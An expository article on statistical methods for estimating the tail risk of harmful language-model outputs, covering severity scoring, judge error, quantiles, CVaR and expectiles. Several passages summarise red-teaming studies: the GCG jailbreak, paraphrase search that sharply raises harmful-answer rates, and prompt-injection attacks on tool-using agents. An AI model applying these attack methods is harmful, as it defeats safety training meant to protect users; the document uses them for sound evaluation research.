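# Estimating the tail risk of AI failures when the search for them is adaptive

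## Severity scores, samples and the tail of harmful outputs

Tail-risk estimation for AI systems estimates how severe a system's worst outputs are and how often they occur. Most of a modern language model's outputs are harmless, a small share are mildly objectionable, and an even smaller share could help someone hurt other people. That last group barely changes the average severity across all outputs, so researchers have borrowed tools from finance and insurance, where rare large losses matter more than day-to-day results. One of these tools is conditional value at risk, the average severity of a specified share of the worst outputs, such as the worst 1%.

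The usual margins of error for these tools assume that the tester drew the test cases at random from a fixed population, but testers who look for dangerous behaviour seldom work that way. In red teaming, people or programs try to get a model to produce harmful output, and they often use the result of one attempt to choose the next. This finds more failures but makes it much harder to estimate how common failures are.

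### How an output gets a severity score

A severity score is a number that a human or automated judge gives to an output, with higher numbers meaning more harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) compares several kinds of automated judges, including language models that follow a grading prompt, smaller classifiers trained for the purpose, and measures of how closely an output resembles known harmful texts.

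Classifiers are the cheapest option, but their scores don't always measure severity. OpenAI's moderation service returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, which the documentation defines as the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. A mild insult can therefore score higher than a veiled bomb recipe. The scores are also more reliable for some categories than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Microsoft's content filter comes closer to a severity scale, since it sorts text into safe, low, medium and high, with a written description of each level.

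With a graded rubric, a language model answers a few set questions about an output, and a formula combines the answers into a score. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), used a rubric that covers whether the model refused and how convincing and specific its answer was. A refusal should bring the score to zero, but the grader, Google's small Gemma-2-9B-it model, missed roughly 30% of verbatim refusals. In one case, the tested model plainly declined to write a sexist email, but the grader recorded no refusal and gave the output 5 for convincing and 4 for specific, which produced a score of 0.875 out of 1.

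Human raters often disagree about how severe an output is. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of disability-related harms, four annotators ranked categories of test prompts in almost the same order of harmfulness, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Their agreement on severity was between 0.43 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Where on the scale raters disagree matters a good deal for the tail. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found most disagreement between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", with extreme mismatches virtually absent, which is fairly reassuring. But *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), in which 17 people rated outputs on a five-point scale, found disagreement above 20% at the severe end for one model, Pixtral 12B.

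Even a perfectly accurate severity score would describe only the output. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expected Harm* that evaluators should also weigh how likely someone is to carry out the harm, which depends on the resources it requires.

### What a pass/fail rate leaves out

The running example is an invented system whose outputs have severity 0 with probability 0.98, severity 0.2 with probability 0.015, severity 0.6 with probability 0.004 and severity 1.0 with probability 0.001. Its mean severity is 0.2 × 0.015 + 0.6 × 0.004 + 1.0 × 0.001 = 0.0064.

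If any score above zero counts as a failure, the system in the running example fails 2% of the time. A system that produces severity 0.2 on 2% of occasions and never anything worse has the same failure rate as one that produces severity 1.0 on 2% of occasions, though few people would consider them equally bad. The rate also depends heavily on the evaluator's cutoff. In the running example, it falls to 0.5% if failure starts at 0.6, and to 0.1% if only the top score counts. Real data show a similar effect. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied two cutoffs that researchers use to one judge's scores on a 1–5 scale. The attacker's success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did.

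Most safety benchmarks report pass/fail rates. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets with a scoring rule, and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on the proportion of outputs that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgment or labels from a language model, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks manually and treat the counts as indicative, but a few coding errors would not change the finding that most benchmarks rely on pass/fail rates.

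The justification matters because an average depends on the distances between levels as well as their order. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed framework for assessing harms, points out that annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, while disagreeing about how much worse. For a test about adolescent mental health, Yu and colleagues asked experts to assign numbers to four clinical levels of urgency, and they settled on 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Applying those numbers to the four levels of the running example lowers the mean from 0.0064 to 0.0041. Spacing the levels equally raises it to 0.0087, more than double the mean under the experts' numbers, even though the outputs and their ranking are the same.

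### Judge error when harm is rare

Wan and colleagues also ran eight automated evaluators over identical outputs from two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The outputs came from an attack called GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. On the same 520 Llama-3 responses, the attack's success rate was 1.9% according to a classifier from the HarmBench test suite, 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation model and 5.0% according to a human annotator. The two automated evaluators also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Across both models, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of 1,040 responses, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had labelled harmful. There was only one annotator, so those labels are a reference point rather than ground truth.

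Rarity makes small error rates expensive. Suppose a judge catches every severity-1.0 output in the running example and wrongly gives the top score to just one in a thousand of the others. Among a million outputs it will flag 1,000 real cases and 999 false ones. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work through the same arithmetic for content on Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Write θ for the true rate of harmful items, r for the share of them that the judge catches, and f for the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. Then

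measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ),

and rearranging gives θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f). Statisticians know this as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Evaluators don't know r and f exactly, so they estimate them by comparing the judge with human labels on a calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from this step. For rare harms, this uncertainty can be much larger than all other sources of error. With 1,000 harmless outputs in the calibration set and a true f of 0.1%, the typical error in the estimate of f is about 0.1 percentage points, as large as f itself. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds that the human labels also contain mistakes, so calibration that ignores them measures agreement with the annotator instead of accuracy.

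Missed failures, by contrast, make the reported failure rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in commercial transaction agents. With a judge that weak, a reported failure rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on how often the judge also raises false alarms. Without separate human checks, a reported rate of zero put no upper limit on the true rate.

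### The reference distribution

A rate of one in a thousand is meaningful only for a stated population of inputs. The reference distribution is that population together with the model's random outputs to it. The inputs might be a month of ordinary customer traffic, or all the requests that a particular attack program would generate. The same model will have a different risk figure for each.

Whether a model produces a harmful output depends partly on chance, both in which input arrives and in which output the model samples. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so they can refuse a request on one occasion and comply on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) represent this by drawing a query from the distribution of queries in deployment, then an output from the model's distribution for that query. They call the chance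 that a given query produces the behaviour in question the query's elicitation probability. The overall rate of the behaviour is the average of these probabilities over queries.

Repeated sampling can reveal harmful outputs that a single answer misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer to each, always choosing the likeliest next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful output. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74.0% produced at least one. Part of the rise may come from errors by the judge that labels the outputs, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge is fallible. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, over 10,000 answers, raise at least one false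 alarm on about 63% of requests that the model always answered harmlessly.

A tester can also fix the inputs and limit any claims to them. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider set of similar questions. Margins of error are larger for the wider set because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions, so two models that differ clearly on the benchmark may not differ clearly on the wider set.

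Independent sampling is the simplest design for the wider claim. Every test case comes from the same reference distribution, and the result of one does not affect the choice of the next. Repeated outputs from the same query do not meet this condition. Suppose the severity-1.0 outputs in the running example all come from one query in a thousand, which produces them every time. A tester who draws 300 queries and samples ten outputs from each has 3,000 outputs but only 300 chances to hit the bad query, and will miss it 74% of the time. If the tester drew a new query for each of the 3,000 outputs, the chance of missing it would be 5%.

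Two functions describe how severity spreads over the reference distribution. The distribution function gives, for each severity, the probability that an output scores that much or less. The exceedance probability is the remainder, the chance that an output scores higher. For the running example they are:

| Severity | Probability of exactly this score | Distribution function | Exceedance probability |
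|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0 |

A tester sees only a sample of outputs, so they report an estimate with a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of many repeated studies. The actual share of studies in which the interval captures the true value is its coverage. If three of 3,000 independent outputs have severity 1.0, the estimated probability of such an output is 0.1%, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. The top of that range is about fourteen times the bottom, which is typical of estimates based on only a few events.

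### Small tests and large deployments

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a million queries will cause one failure on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. A deployment that handles a million queries every day will probably have a failure within a few days. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries, the one-in-a-million failure happens about a thousand times.

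Tests of ordinary size can easily miss much more common events. In the running example, the probability that 3,000 independent outputs include none of severity 1.0 is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A tester who drew such a sample would see nothing worse than 0.6 and might reasonably conclude that the system never does anything worse. With 313 outputs, one for each StrongREJECT request, the chance of missing severity 1.0 is 73%. A million user queries would produce about a thousand such outputs.

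### Searching for failures

Given those odds, testers use adaptive search, in which earlier results influence which inputs they try next or when they stop. A human red-teamer who gets a partial answer rephrases the question and tries again. A program can do the same thousands of times, keeping the highest-scoring prompts and altering them again. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found 33 that look for new forms of known risks, with methods such as red teaming and automated mutation of prompts.

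Small changes of wording can help such a search by greatly raising the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each StrongREJECT request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B at roughly one in eight million for the original wording and 28% for the worst of the 25 paraphrases. A searcher can gain that increase in a single step by keeping the paraphrase, then continue from there. The searcher accumulates the judge's errors as well as the model's, since a harmless output with a wrongly high score looks like progress.

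Suppose a red team makes 3,000 attempts of this kind on the system in the running example and finds 60 outputs of severity 1.0, or 2% of attempts, which is twenty times the rate in the reference distribution. If the judge was right, all 60 failures are real, and the developer will want to fix them. But ordinary users do not send prompts refined over dozens of rounds, and a second red team with a different first success might have searched elsewhere and found six failures, or 600. It is therefore unclear what population the 60 failures are a sample of.

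## Quantiles, conditional value at risk and distortion risk measures

Anyone turning a red team's 60 failures into a risk figure must first choose a risk measure. The choice is easier to understand if we set aside adaptive search and assume the reference distribution is fully known, as it is in the running example.

### Quantiles

The quantile at level p is the lowest severity s such that at least a share p of outputs score s or less. In finance it is called value at risk. In the running example, 98% of outputs score 0 and 99.5% score 0.2 or less, so the 0.95-quantile is 0 and the 0.99-quantile is 0.2. The 0.999-quantile is 0.6.

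A quantile is easy to state in plain words, such as "99% of outputs score 0.2 or less", but it doesn't measure how bad the remaining 1% are. Suppose an update raises all of the worst 0.5% of outputs to severity 1.0. Top-severity outputs are now five times as common, but the 0.99-quantile is still 0.2. The quantile doesn't change when probability moves around on either side of it without crossing it, a property that *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) calls locality.

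*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two robot controllers. The first has a loss of 1, 2 or 3 units, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second has a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion units, with the same probabilities. The 0.7-quantile is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so anyone who relied on it would choose the second, despite its one-in-five chance of a ten-billion-unit loss.

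A quantile at too low a level also can't distinguish between systems that rarely cause harm. For example, the 0.95-quantile of harm is 0 for every system that produces harmful output less than 5% of the time.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level p is the average severity of the worst 1 − p of outputs. Equivalently, it is the average of all the quantiles above p:

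CVaR at level p = (1 / (1 − p)) × ∫ q(t) dt, with t running from p to 1,

where q(t) is the quantile at level t. At level 0.99, the worst 1% of outputs in the running example consists of the 0.1% that score 1.0, the 0.4% that score 0.6, and enough of those that score 0.2 to make up the other 0.5%. The average is

(0.001 × 1.0 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.005 × 0.2) / 0.01 = 0.44.

After the imaginary update, the same calculation gives 0.6, so CVaR registers the change that the quantile missed.

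At level 0.95, CVaR is 0.128. The worst 5% of outputs includes every harmful one, plus 3% that score 0, so CVaR is the mean severity of 0.0064 divided by 0.05. Whenever the share of harmless outputs is at least the level p, CVaR is a fixed multiple of the mean and ranks systems in the same order. For systems that are harmless 98% of the time, CVaR at 0.95 therefore gives an evaluator no more information than the mean. To learn more, the evaluator needs a level above the share of harmless outputs, and therefore a larger sample.

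Some authors define CVaR as the average of all scores at or above the quantile. The two definitions agree for continuous scores but can differ when scores tie, as severity scores often do. In the running example the 0.95-quantile is 0, so every output is at or above it, and this version of CVaR at 0.95 is just the overall mean, 0.0064. At 0.99 this version gives 0.32 instead of 0.44. Anyone who compares published figures needs to know which definition the authors used.

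### Distortion risk measures

The mean, the quantile and CVaR are all weighted averages of quantiles. The mean gives every quantile the same weight, CVaR gives equal weight to those above p and none to the rest, and the quantile puts all its weight at a single level. A distortion risk measure allows any weights that are not negative and that add up to 1:

R = ∫ w(t) q(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

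For a single quantile, the weight is a point mass instead of a function. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) apply distortion risk measures to human ratings of language-model outputs and let the user choose the weights.

There is an equivalent form that uses exceedance probabilities. For scores that are never negative,

R = ∫ g(P(S > x)) dx, with x running from 0 upwards,

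where S is the severity of a random output and g is a distortion function, which never decreases and satisfies g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. According to *Distortion risk measures of sums of two counter-monotonic risks* (2025), Wang introduced the class, taking the distortion function from Yaari's theory of choice under risk. The idea is to exaggerate the probabilities of bad outcomes and then compute an ordinary mean. If g(u) = u, there is no exaggeration and the result is the mean. Where g is smooth, the weight on the quantile at level t is the slope of g at 1 − t, which links the two forms.

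The running example has only three harmful scores, so the integral reduces to a short sum. The chance of exceeding x is 0.02 for x from 0 to 0.2, 0.005 from 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.001 from 0.6 to 1.0. Therefore

R = 0.2 × g(0.02) + 0.4 × g(0.005) + 0.4 × g(0.001).

| Measure | g(u) | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | u | 0.0064 |
| Quantile at 0.99 | 1 if u > 0.01, otherwise 0 | 0.2 |
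| CVaR at 0.99 | u / 0.01, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.44 |
| Wang transform, r = 1 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + r) | 0.060 |
| Proportional-hazards transform, power ½ | √u | 0.069 |

In the Wang transform, Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and r sets how far the transform shifts probabilities towards bad outcomes. The proportional-hazards transform raises each exceedance probability to a power between 0 and 1, which increases smaller probabilities by a larger factor. With a power of 1/2, an exceedance probability of 0.02 becomes 0.141, about seven times as large, while 0.001 becomes 0.032, about 32 times as large.

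Both transforms use the whole distribution, while CVaR ignores everything below its cutoff. *Modeling Risk and Return using Dirichlet Process Prior* (2018) treats this as CVaR's main drawback and prefers the Wang transform. In the running example, CVaR at 0.999 is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if every other output rose to severity 0.6. However, "the average of the worst 1%" is easy to explain, whereas a shift of one unit on the normal scale is much harder to explain or to justify over a shift of two.

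### The four coherence axioms

Several of these measures would be defensible, so researchers have looked for properties that any sensible one should have. The best-known list comes from Artzner and colleagues, who called a risk measure coherent if it satisfies four axioms. For severity scores they are:

- Monotonicity: if one system scores at least as high as another on every draw, its risk is at least as high.
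- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- Subadditivity: the risk of the sum of two scores is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

Some popular risk measures violate monotonicity, even though it seems an obvious requirement. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose costs are 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability with one whose costs are 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same circumstances. The first controller's cost is never higher than the second's. Yet its mean plus variance is higher, at 3.75 compared with 3.44, because raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces the variance by more than it raises the mean.

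Every distortion risk measure satisfies the first three axioms. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) states that it also satisfies the fourth, subadditivity, exactly when g is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. CVaR and the proportional-hazards transform meet this condition, as does the Wang transform when r is zero or more. The quantile does not, because its g stays at 0 and then jumps to 1.

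Concavity is enough because it means the slope of g never increases, so the weights on the quantiles never fall as severity rises. For a finite set of equally likely draws, the measure gives the largest weight to the worst draw and the next largest to the next worst, and no other assignment of the same weights produces a higher average. If we add a second set of scores to the first, draw by draw, the measure assigns the weights according to the ranking of the sums. Applied to either set alone, that assignment gives an average no higher than the set's own risk. The risk of the sum is therefore at most the sum of the two risks.

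The quantile of a total can exceed the sum of its components' quantiles. Suppose an assistant produces text and an image for each request. Each output has a 0.6% chance of severity 1.0 and otherwise scores 0, and the two fail independently. The 0.99-quantile is 0 for each output, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.994² = 1.196%, so the 0.99-quantile of the total is 1.0. CVaR at 0.99 is 0.6 for each output and about 1.004 for the total, which is below the sum of the two individual values, 1.2.

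Coherent distortion measures are also called spectral risk measures. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that each one is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, where the CVaR at level 0 is the mean. For example, half the mean plus half the CVaR at level 0.99 is a coherent measure, and it equals about 0.223 in the running example. If a developer publishes CVaR at many levels, readers can therefore approximate whichever coherent distortion measure they prefer.

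### Does subadditivity matter for harmful outputs?

In finance, the argument for subadditivity is about diversification. A bank that holds two portfolios can offset losses on one with gains on the other, so a measure that rates the combination as riskier than the sum of its parts would discourage banks from diversifying. *Risk Measures in Quantitative Finance* (2009) calls subadditivity the most important of the axioms for this reason. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

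Very little of this carries over directly to harmful outputs. Amounts of money can be added, but two outputs of severity 0.2 are not obviously equivalent to one of severity 0.4, and a harmless poem does not offset a bomb recipe. Majumdar and Pavone begin their case for using the axioms in robotics by assuming that costs are in money. They also admit that the diversification argument becomes unclear when the two parts cannot operate separately, as with a humanoid robot's posture and gaze direction.

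AI developers more often pool risks by mixing traffic, sending some requests to one model and some to another. Subadditivity applies only to sums of scores, so the CVaR of mixed traffic can be higher than that of either model. Suppose model A always produces severity 0.5, while model B produces 1.0 on 0.5% of requests and 0 on the rest. CVaR at 0.99 is 0.5 for both. If a developer sends half the traffic to each, the worst 1% consists of 0.25% at severity 1.0 and 0.75% at 0.5, and CVaR rises to 0.625. The same behaviour is why CVaR is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring function can rank rival estimates of it on data. A quantile of mixed traffic always lies between the quantiles of the two models.

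Subadditivity is still useful where harms accumulate, as when an agent takes several actions in a row and each can do separate damage. If a developer limits the CVaR of each step, the sum of those limits is a valid limit on the CVaR of the whole task. Quantile limits don't guarantee this, as the example of the assistant with text and images showed.

In AI testing, a better argument for coherence than diversification is that any coherent measure equals the highest mean severity over some set of alternative populations. For CVaR at 0.99, the set contains every population in which no draw is more than 100 times as likely as in the reference distribution. In the running example, the worst of these populations has severity 1.0 on 10% of draws, 0.6 on 40% and 0.2 on 50%, so its mean is 0.44. A developer who is unsure whether next month's users will resemble this month's can therefore use CVaR as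 an upper bound on mean severity, provided no request becomes more than 100 times as likely. The bound does not cover an attacker who finds one rare prompt and sends it repeatedly, because that can make the prompt far more than 100 times as likely.

### Dependence on the severity scale

Quantiles have a clear advantage over CVaR in that if an evaluator renumbers the severity levels but keeps their order, each quantile stays at the same level and takes that level's new number. In the running example, the 0.99-quantile is the second of the four levels, whatever number that level is given. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) calls this property ordinality and proves that the only measures with it are quantiles, in a generalised form that allows for uncertain probabilities.

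CVaR depends on the spacing between the levels. In the running example, CVaR at 0.99 falls from 0.44 to 0.31 with the values that Yu and colleagues' clinical experts chose (0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1), and rises to 0.53 with equal spacing. Changing the units of the whole scale changes every system's risk in the same way, because CVaR is positively homogeneous and translation invariant. But stretching one part of the scale more than another can change how systems compare.

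That kind of stretching can change which of two systems looks worse. Suppose the worst 1% of one system's outputs are all at the third level, while the worst 1% of another's are 40% at the fourth level and 60% at the second. Under the experts' numbers, the second system looks worse, with a CVaR at 0.99 of 0.46 against 0.40, but under equal spacing the first does, with 0.67 against 0.60. The 0.995-quantile ranks the first as worse under any spacing, but only because the second system's most severe outputs lie beyond that quantile and don't affect it.

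This is a serious problem for ordinal rubrics, which fix only the order of the levels. Automated scores have the same problem, even with decimal places. Chen, Shen and colleagues point out that machine-generated scores have no inherent scale. A toxicity score of 0.85, for example, could be unacceptable in a workplace conversation and acceptable in historical research. Their method uses the machine score only to filter candidate answers and measures the risk on human ratings. This removes the dependence on the machine's scale, but a CVaR of human ratings still depends on the numbers the raters used.

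If one system has a higher exceedance probability than another at every severity, every distortion risk measure ranks the first system as at least as risky under any spacing of the severity levels that preserves their order. The evaluator then doesn't have to defend a particular spacing. If the exceedance curves cross, the evaluator has to defend the spacing or show that the ranking holds under several plausible alternatives.

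### Tail measures in evaluations of language models

Tail-based ranking of language models goes back to *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023; published at ICML 2024). They scored models so that higher was better, which puts the dangerous tail at the low end. One model dominates another in the second-order sense if the average score of its worst outputs is at least as high, whatever share of outputs counts as "worst", which amounts to comparing CVaR at every level. Few pairs of models meet this strict condition, so they measured how far each pair fell short of it and ranked the models on the result.

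Nitsure and colleagues tested how well 12 models followed instructions, using 5,000 test examples and combining eight automatic metrics into one score. Flan-T5, an early Google model, ranked sixth by mean win rate and last by the tail-based order. This gap is not strong evidence that averages hide bad tails, because mean win rate is not an average score. It measures how often a model beats its rivals and ignores the margin, so a narrow defeat counts the same as a large one. A ranking that compared the models' quantiles, without averaging over the tail, put Flan-T5 eleventh, so most of its fall came from abandoning win counts. The study did not report a ranking by plain mean score, so its results can't show whether the tail and the mean disagree.

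In a separate test of toxicity, they compared five open models on about 20,000 prompts, with ten completions per prompt. The quantile-based and tail-based rankings agreed, with a few exceptions. The choice of prompts affected the rankings more. Judged on the completions alone, MPT-30B ranked safest on toxic prompts and Llama 2 7B on non-toxic ones.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) reports both the mean and CVaR for 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. SHARP turns these judgments into four harm scores between 0 and 1, h₁ to h₄, and combines them into a single score, H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄). It then computes the cumulative log-risk, L = −log(1 − H), with a tiny constant added to keep the logarithm finite. The main result for each model is the CVaR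 of L at level 0.95, which is roughly the average of L over the model's worst 45 prompts.

CVaR ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. The ranking was almost the same as by the mean. Of the 11 models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed places:

| Model | Mean log-risk (95% interval) | CVaR at 0.95 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 (0.387–0.516) | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) |
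| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 (0.402–0.524) | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) |

The intervals overlap heavily on both measures, so even this swap may be chance.

Abhishek and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than these numbers support. They present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as changing order under CVaR, but the two models rank seventh and eighth on both the mean and CVaR. They also write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. In their results, whenever one model's CVaR is more than double another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. The absolute gaps between models are larger under CVaR, but the relative gaps are smaller. The riskiest model's CVaR is about five times the safest model's, while its mean is nearly 14 times as high.

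SHARP also provides a real example of scale dependence. L rises whenever H does, so the two scores rank individual answers the same way. But the logarithm stretches the top of the scale so much that going from 0.99 to 0.999 on H adds as much to L as going from 0 to 0.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly riskier than Qwen3-235B by CVaR of H (0.971 against 0.967) but slightly less risky by CVaR of L (3.868 against 3.895). The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence about those two models, but it shows that a change of scale can reverse a published ranking. Earlier in the calculation, SHARP converts its judges' 1-to-10 severity ratings into numbers by assuming that the steps between ratings are equal.

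A tail measure can also limit what a system does while it is running. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses one to control agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Before each step, the method samples 200 possible outcomes and assigns each a loss. It then takes a weighted average of the losses above the 0.95-quantile. If this average exceeds what remains of a budget for the whole task, the method rejects the step and tries another. The weights rise with severity, but only by about 5% from the bottom of the tail to the top, so the measure is almost the same as CVaR at 0.95.

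To test whether the tail mattered, Pan and colleagues replaced this tail average with the ordinary average. Under attacks that insert malicious instructions into the user's request, the attackers' success rate rose from 43.50% to 69.75% against an agent built on Llama 3 70B, and from 48.40% to 77.75% against one built on GPT-5.2. An average over the tail is never lower than the average over all outcomes, so if the budget stayed the same, the tail version was a stricter test, and a smaller budget might have given the ordinary average some of the same benefit. Stricter testing would not explain everything, because with the ordinary average the Llama agent also completed fewer tasks when nobody was attacking it (49.50% against 58.25%).

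Another of their comparisons is harder to interpret. Removing the rising weights raised the attackers' success rate from 43.50% to 50.50% against the Llama agent and from 48.40% to 63.00% against the GPT-5.2 agent. A 5% difference in weights seems too small to have such an effect, so something else may have changed between the two versions, or results may vary a lot between runs.

The costs depend on a chosen scale. A rule-based part of the method gives each action a starting cost of 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 for low, medium, high or critical risk, then multiplies it for features such as irreversibility. With different spacing between these values, the same budget would block different actions. Pan and colleagues did not rank models by both tail risk and the mean, so their experiments give evidence on whether a tail limit makes an agent safer, but not on whether it would change anyone's choice of model.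 Of the three studies, only SHARP compares the two rankings directly, and they were nearly identical.

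## Expectiles

SHARP and the other language-model studies of tail risk use CVaR or closely related measures. CVaR is not elicitable, which matters when two teams estimate it for the same system and disagree. Expectiles are both elicitable and coherent, but they are harder to explain.

### Definition

The mean of the severity S is the number e that minimises the average squared distance E[(S − e)²]. Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, introduced expectiles by giving different weights to distances above and below e. The expectile at level t minimises

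E[t·((S − e)₊)² + (1 − t)·((e − S)₊)²],

where (x)₊ equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. At t = 0.5 the weights are equal and the expectile is the mean. At t = 0.99, squared distances to outputs above e count 99 times as much as those below, which pulls e towards the severe end.

Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives the balance condition:

t·E[(S − e)₊] = (1 − t)·E[(e − S)₊].

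At level 0.99, the average shortfall below the expectile is therefore 99 times the average excess above it. If the mean is finite, exactly one number satisfies the condition, but a quantile is not always unique. In the running example, any number from 0.2 up to 0.6 separates the mildest 99.5% of outputs from the worst 0.5%.

To solve the running example at t = 0.99, we guess which two severity levels e lies between, then check the answer. If e were between 0 and 0.2, the balance condition would give 0.214, which is outside that range. If e is between 0.2 and 0.6, then

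average excess = 0.004 × (0.6 − e) + 0.001 × (1 − e) = 0.0034 − 0.005e,

average shortfall = 0.98 × e + 0.015 × (e − 0.2) = 0.995e − 0.003.

The balance condition is 0.99 × (0.0034 − 0.005e) = 0.01 × (0.995e − 0.003), which simplifies to 0.003396 = 0.0149e. The expectile is about 0.228, which is in the right range.

The expectile lies between the quantile of 0.2 and the CVaR of 0.44 at the same level. It rises to 0.334 after the imaginary update that raised the worst 0.5% of outputs to severity 1.0, while the quantile does not change. Fernandes, Henriques and Mendes (2026) write in *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* that expectiles above level 0.5 are always below the quantile and CVaR at the same level. The running example contradicts this for the quantile. Their claim fits typical financial losses better than a score that is nearly always zero.

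### Pass/fail scores

Suppose an output scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average excess is p(1 − e) and the average shortfall is (1 − p)e, so

e = tp / (tp + (1 − t)(1 − p)).

In terms of odds, e/(1 − e) is the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/(1 − t), which is 99 at level 0.99. The three measures at that level are:

| Failure rate | Quantile | CVaR | Expectile |
|---|---|---|---|
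| 0.01% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 0.669 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.917 |

For rare failures the expectile is almost the same as CVaR. CVaR reaches its maximum at a failure rate of 1%, so it can't distinguish between systems that fail more often, while the expectile keeps rising. But with only pass/fail data, the expectile ranks systems exactly as the failure rate does, so an evaluator gains nothing by using it.

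### Why expectiles are coherent

Expectiles, like CVaR, are coherent because each one is the highest mean severity over some set of alternative populations. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2013) describes the set for expectiles, using a result by Bellini and colleagues. Each alternative population multiplies each draw's probability by a factor, and the largest factor is at most t/(1 − t) times the smallest. This holds for any t of at least 0.5.

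In the running example at level 0.99, the worst such population multiplies the probability of every output above 0.228 by about 66 and of every output below it by about 0.67. Severity is then 1.0 on 6.6% of draws, 0.6 on 26.6%, 0.2 on 1.0% and 0 on 65.8%, which gives a mean of 0.228. The worst population for CVaR contains no harmless outputs. A developer who expects dangerous requests to become more common next month, but doesn't expect the ordinary ones to disappear, may find the expectile's set more realistic than CVaR's.

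The factors average 1, so the smallest is at most 1 and the largest is at most 99. CVaR at 0.99 allows any factor up to 100, so its set includes all of the expectile's populations. The expectile is therefore never higher than CVaR at the same level.

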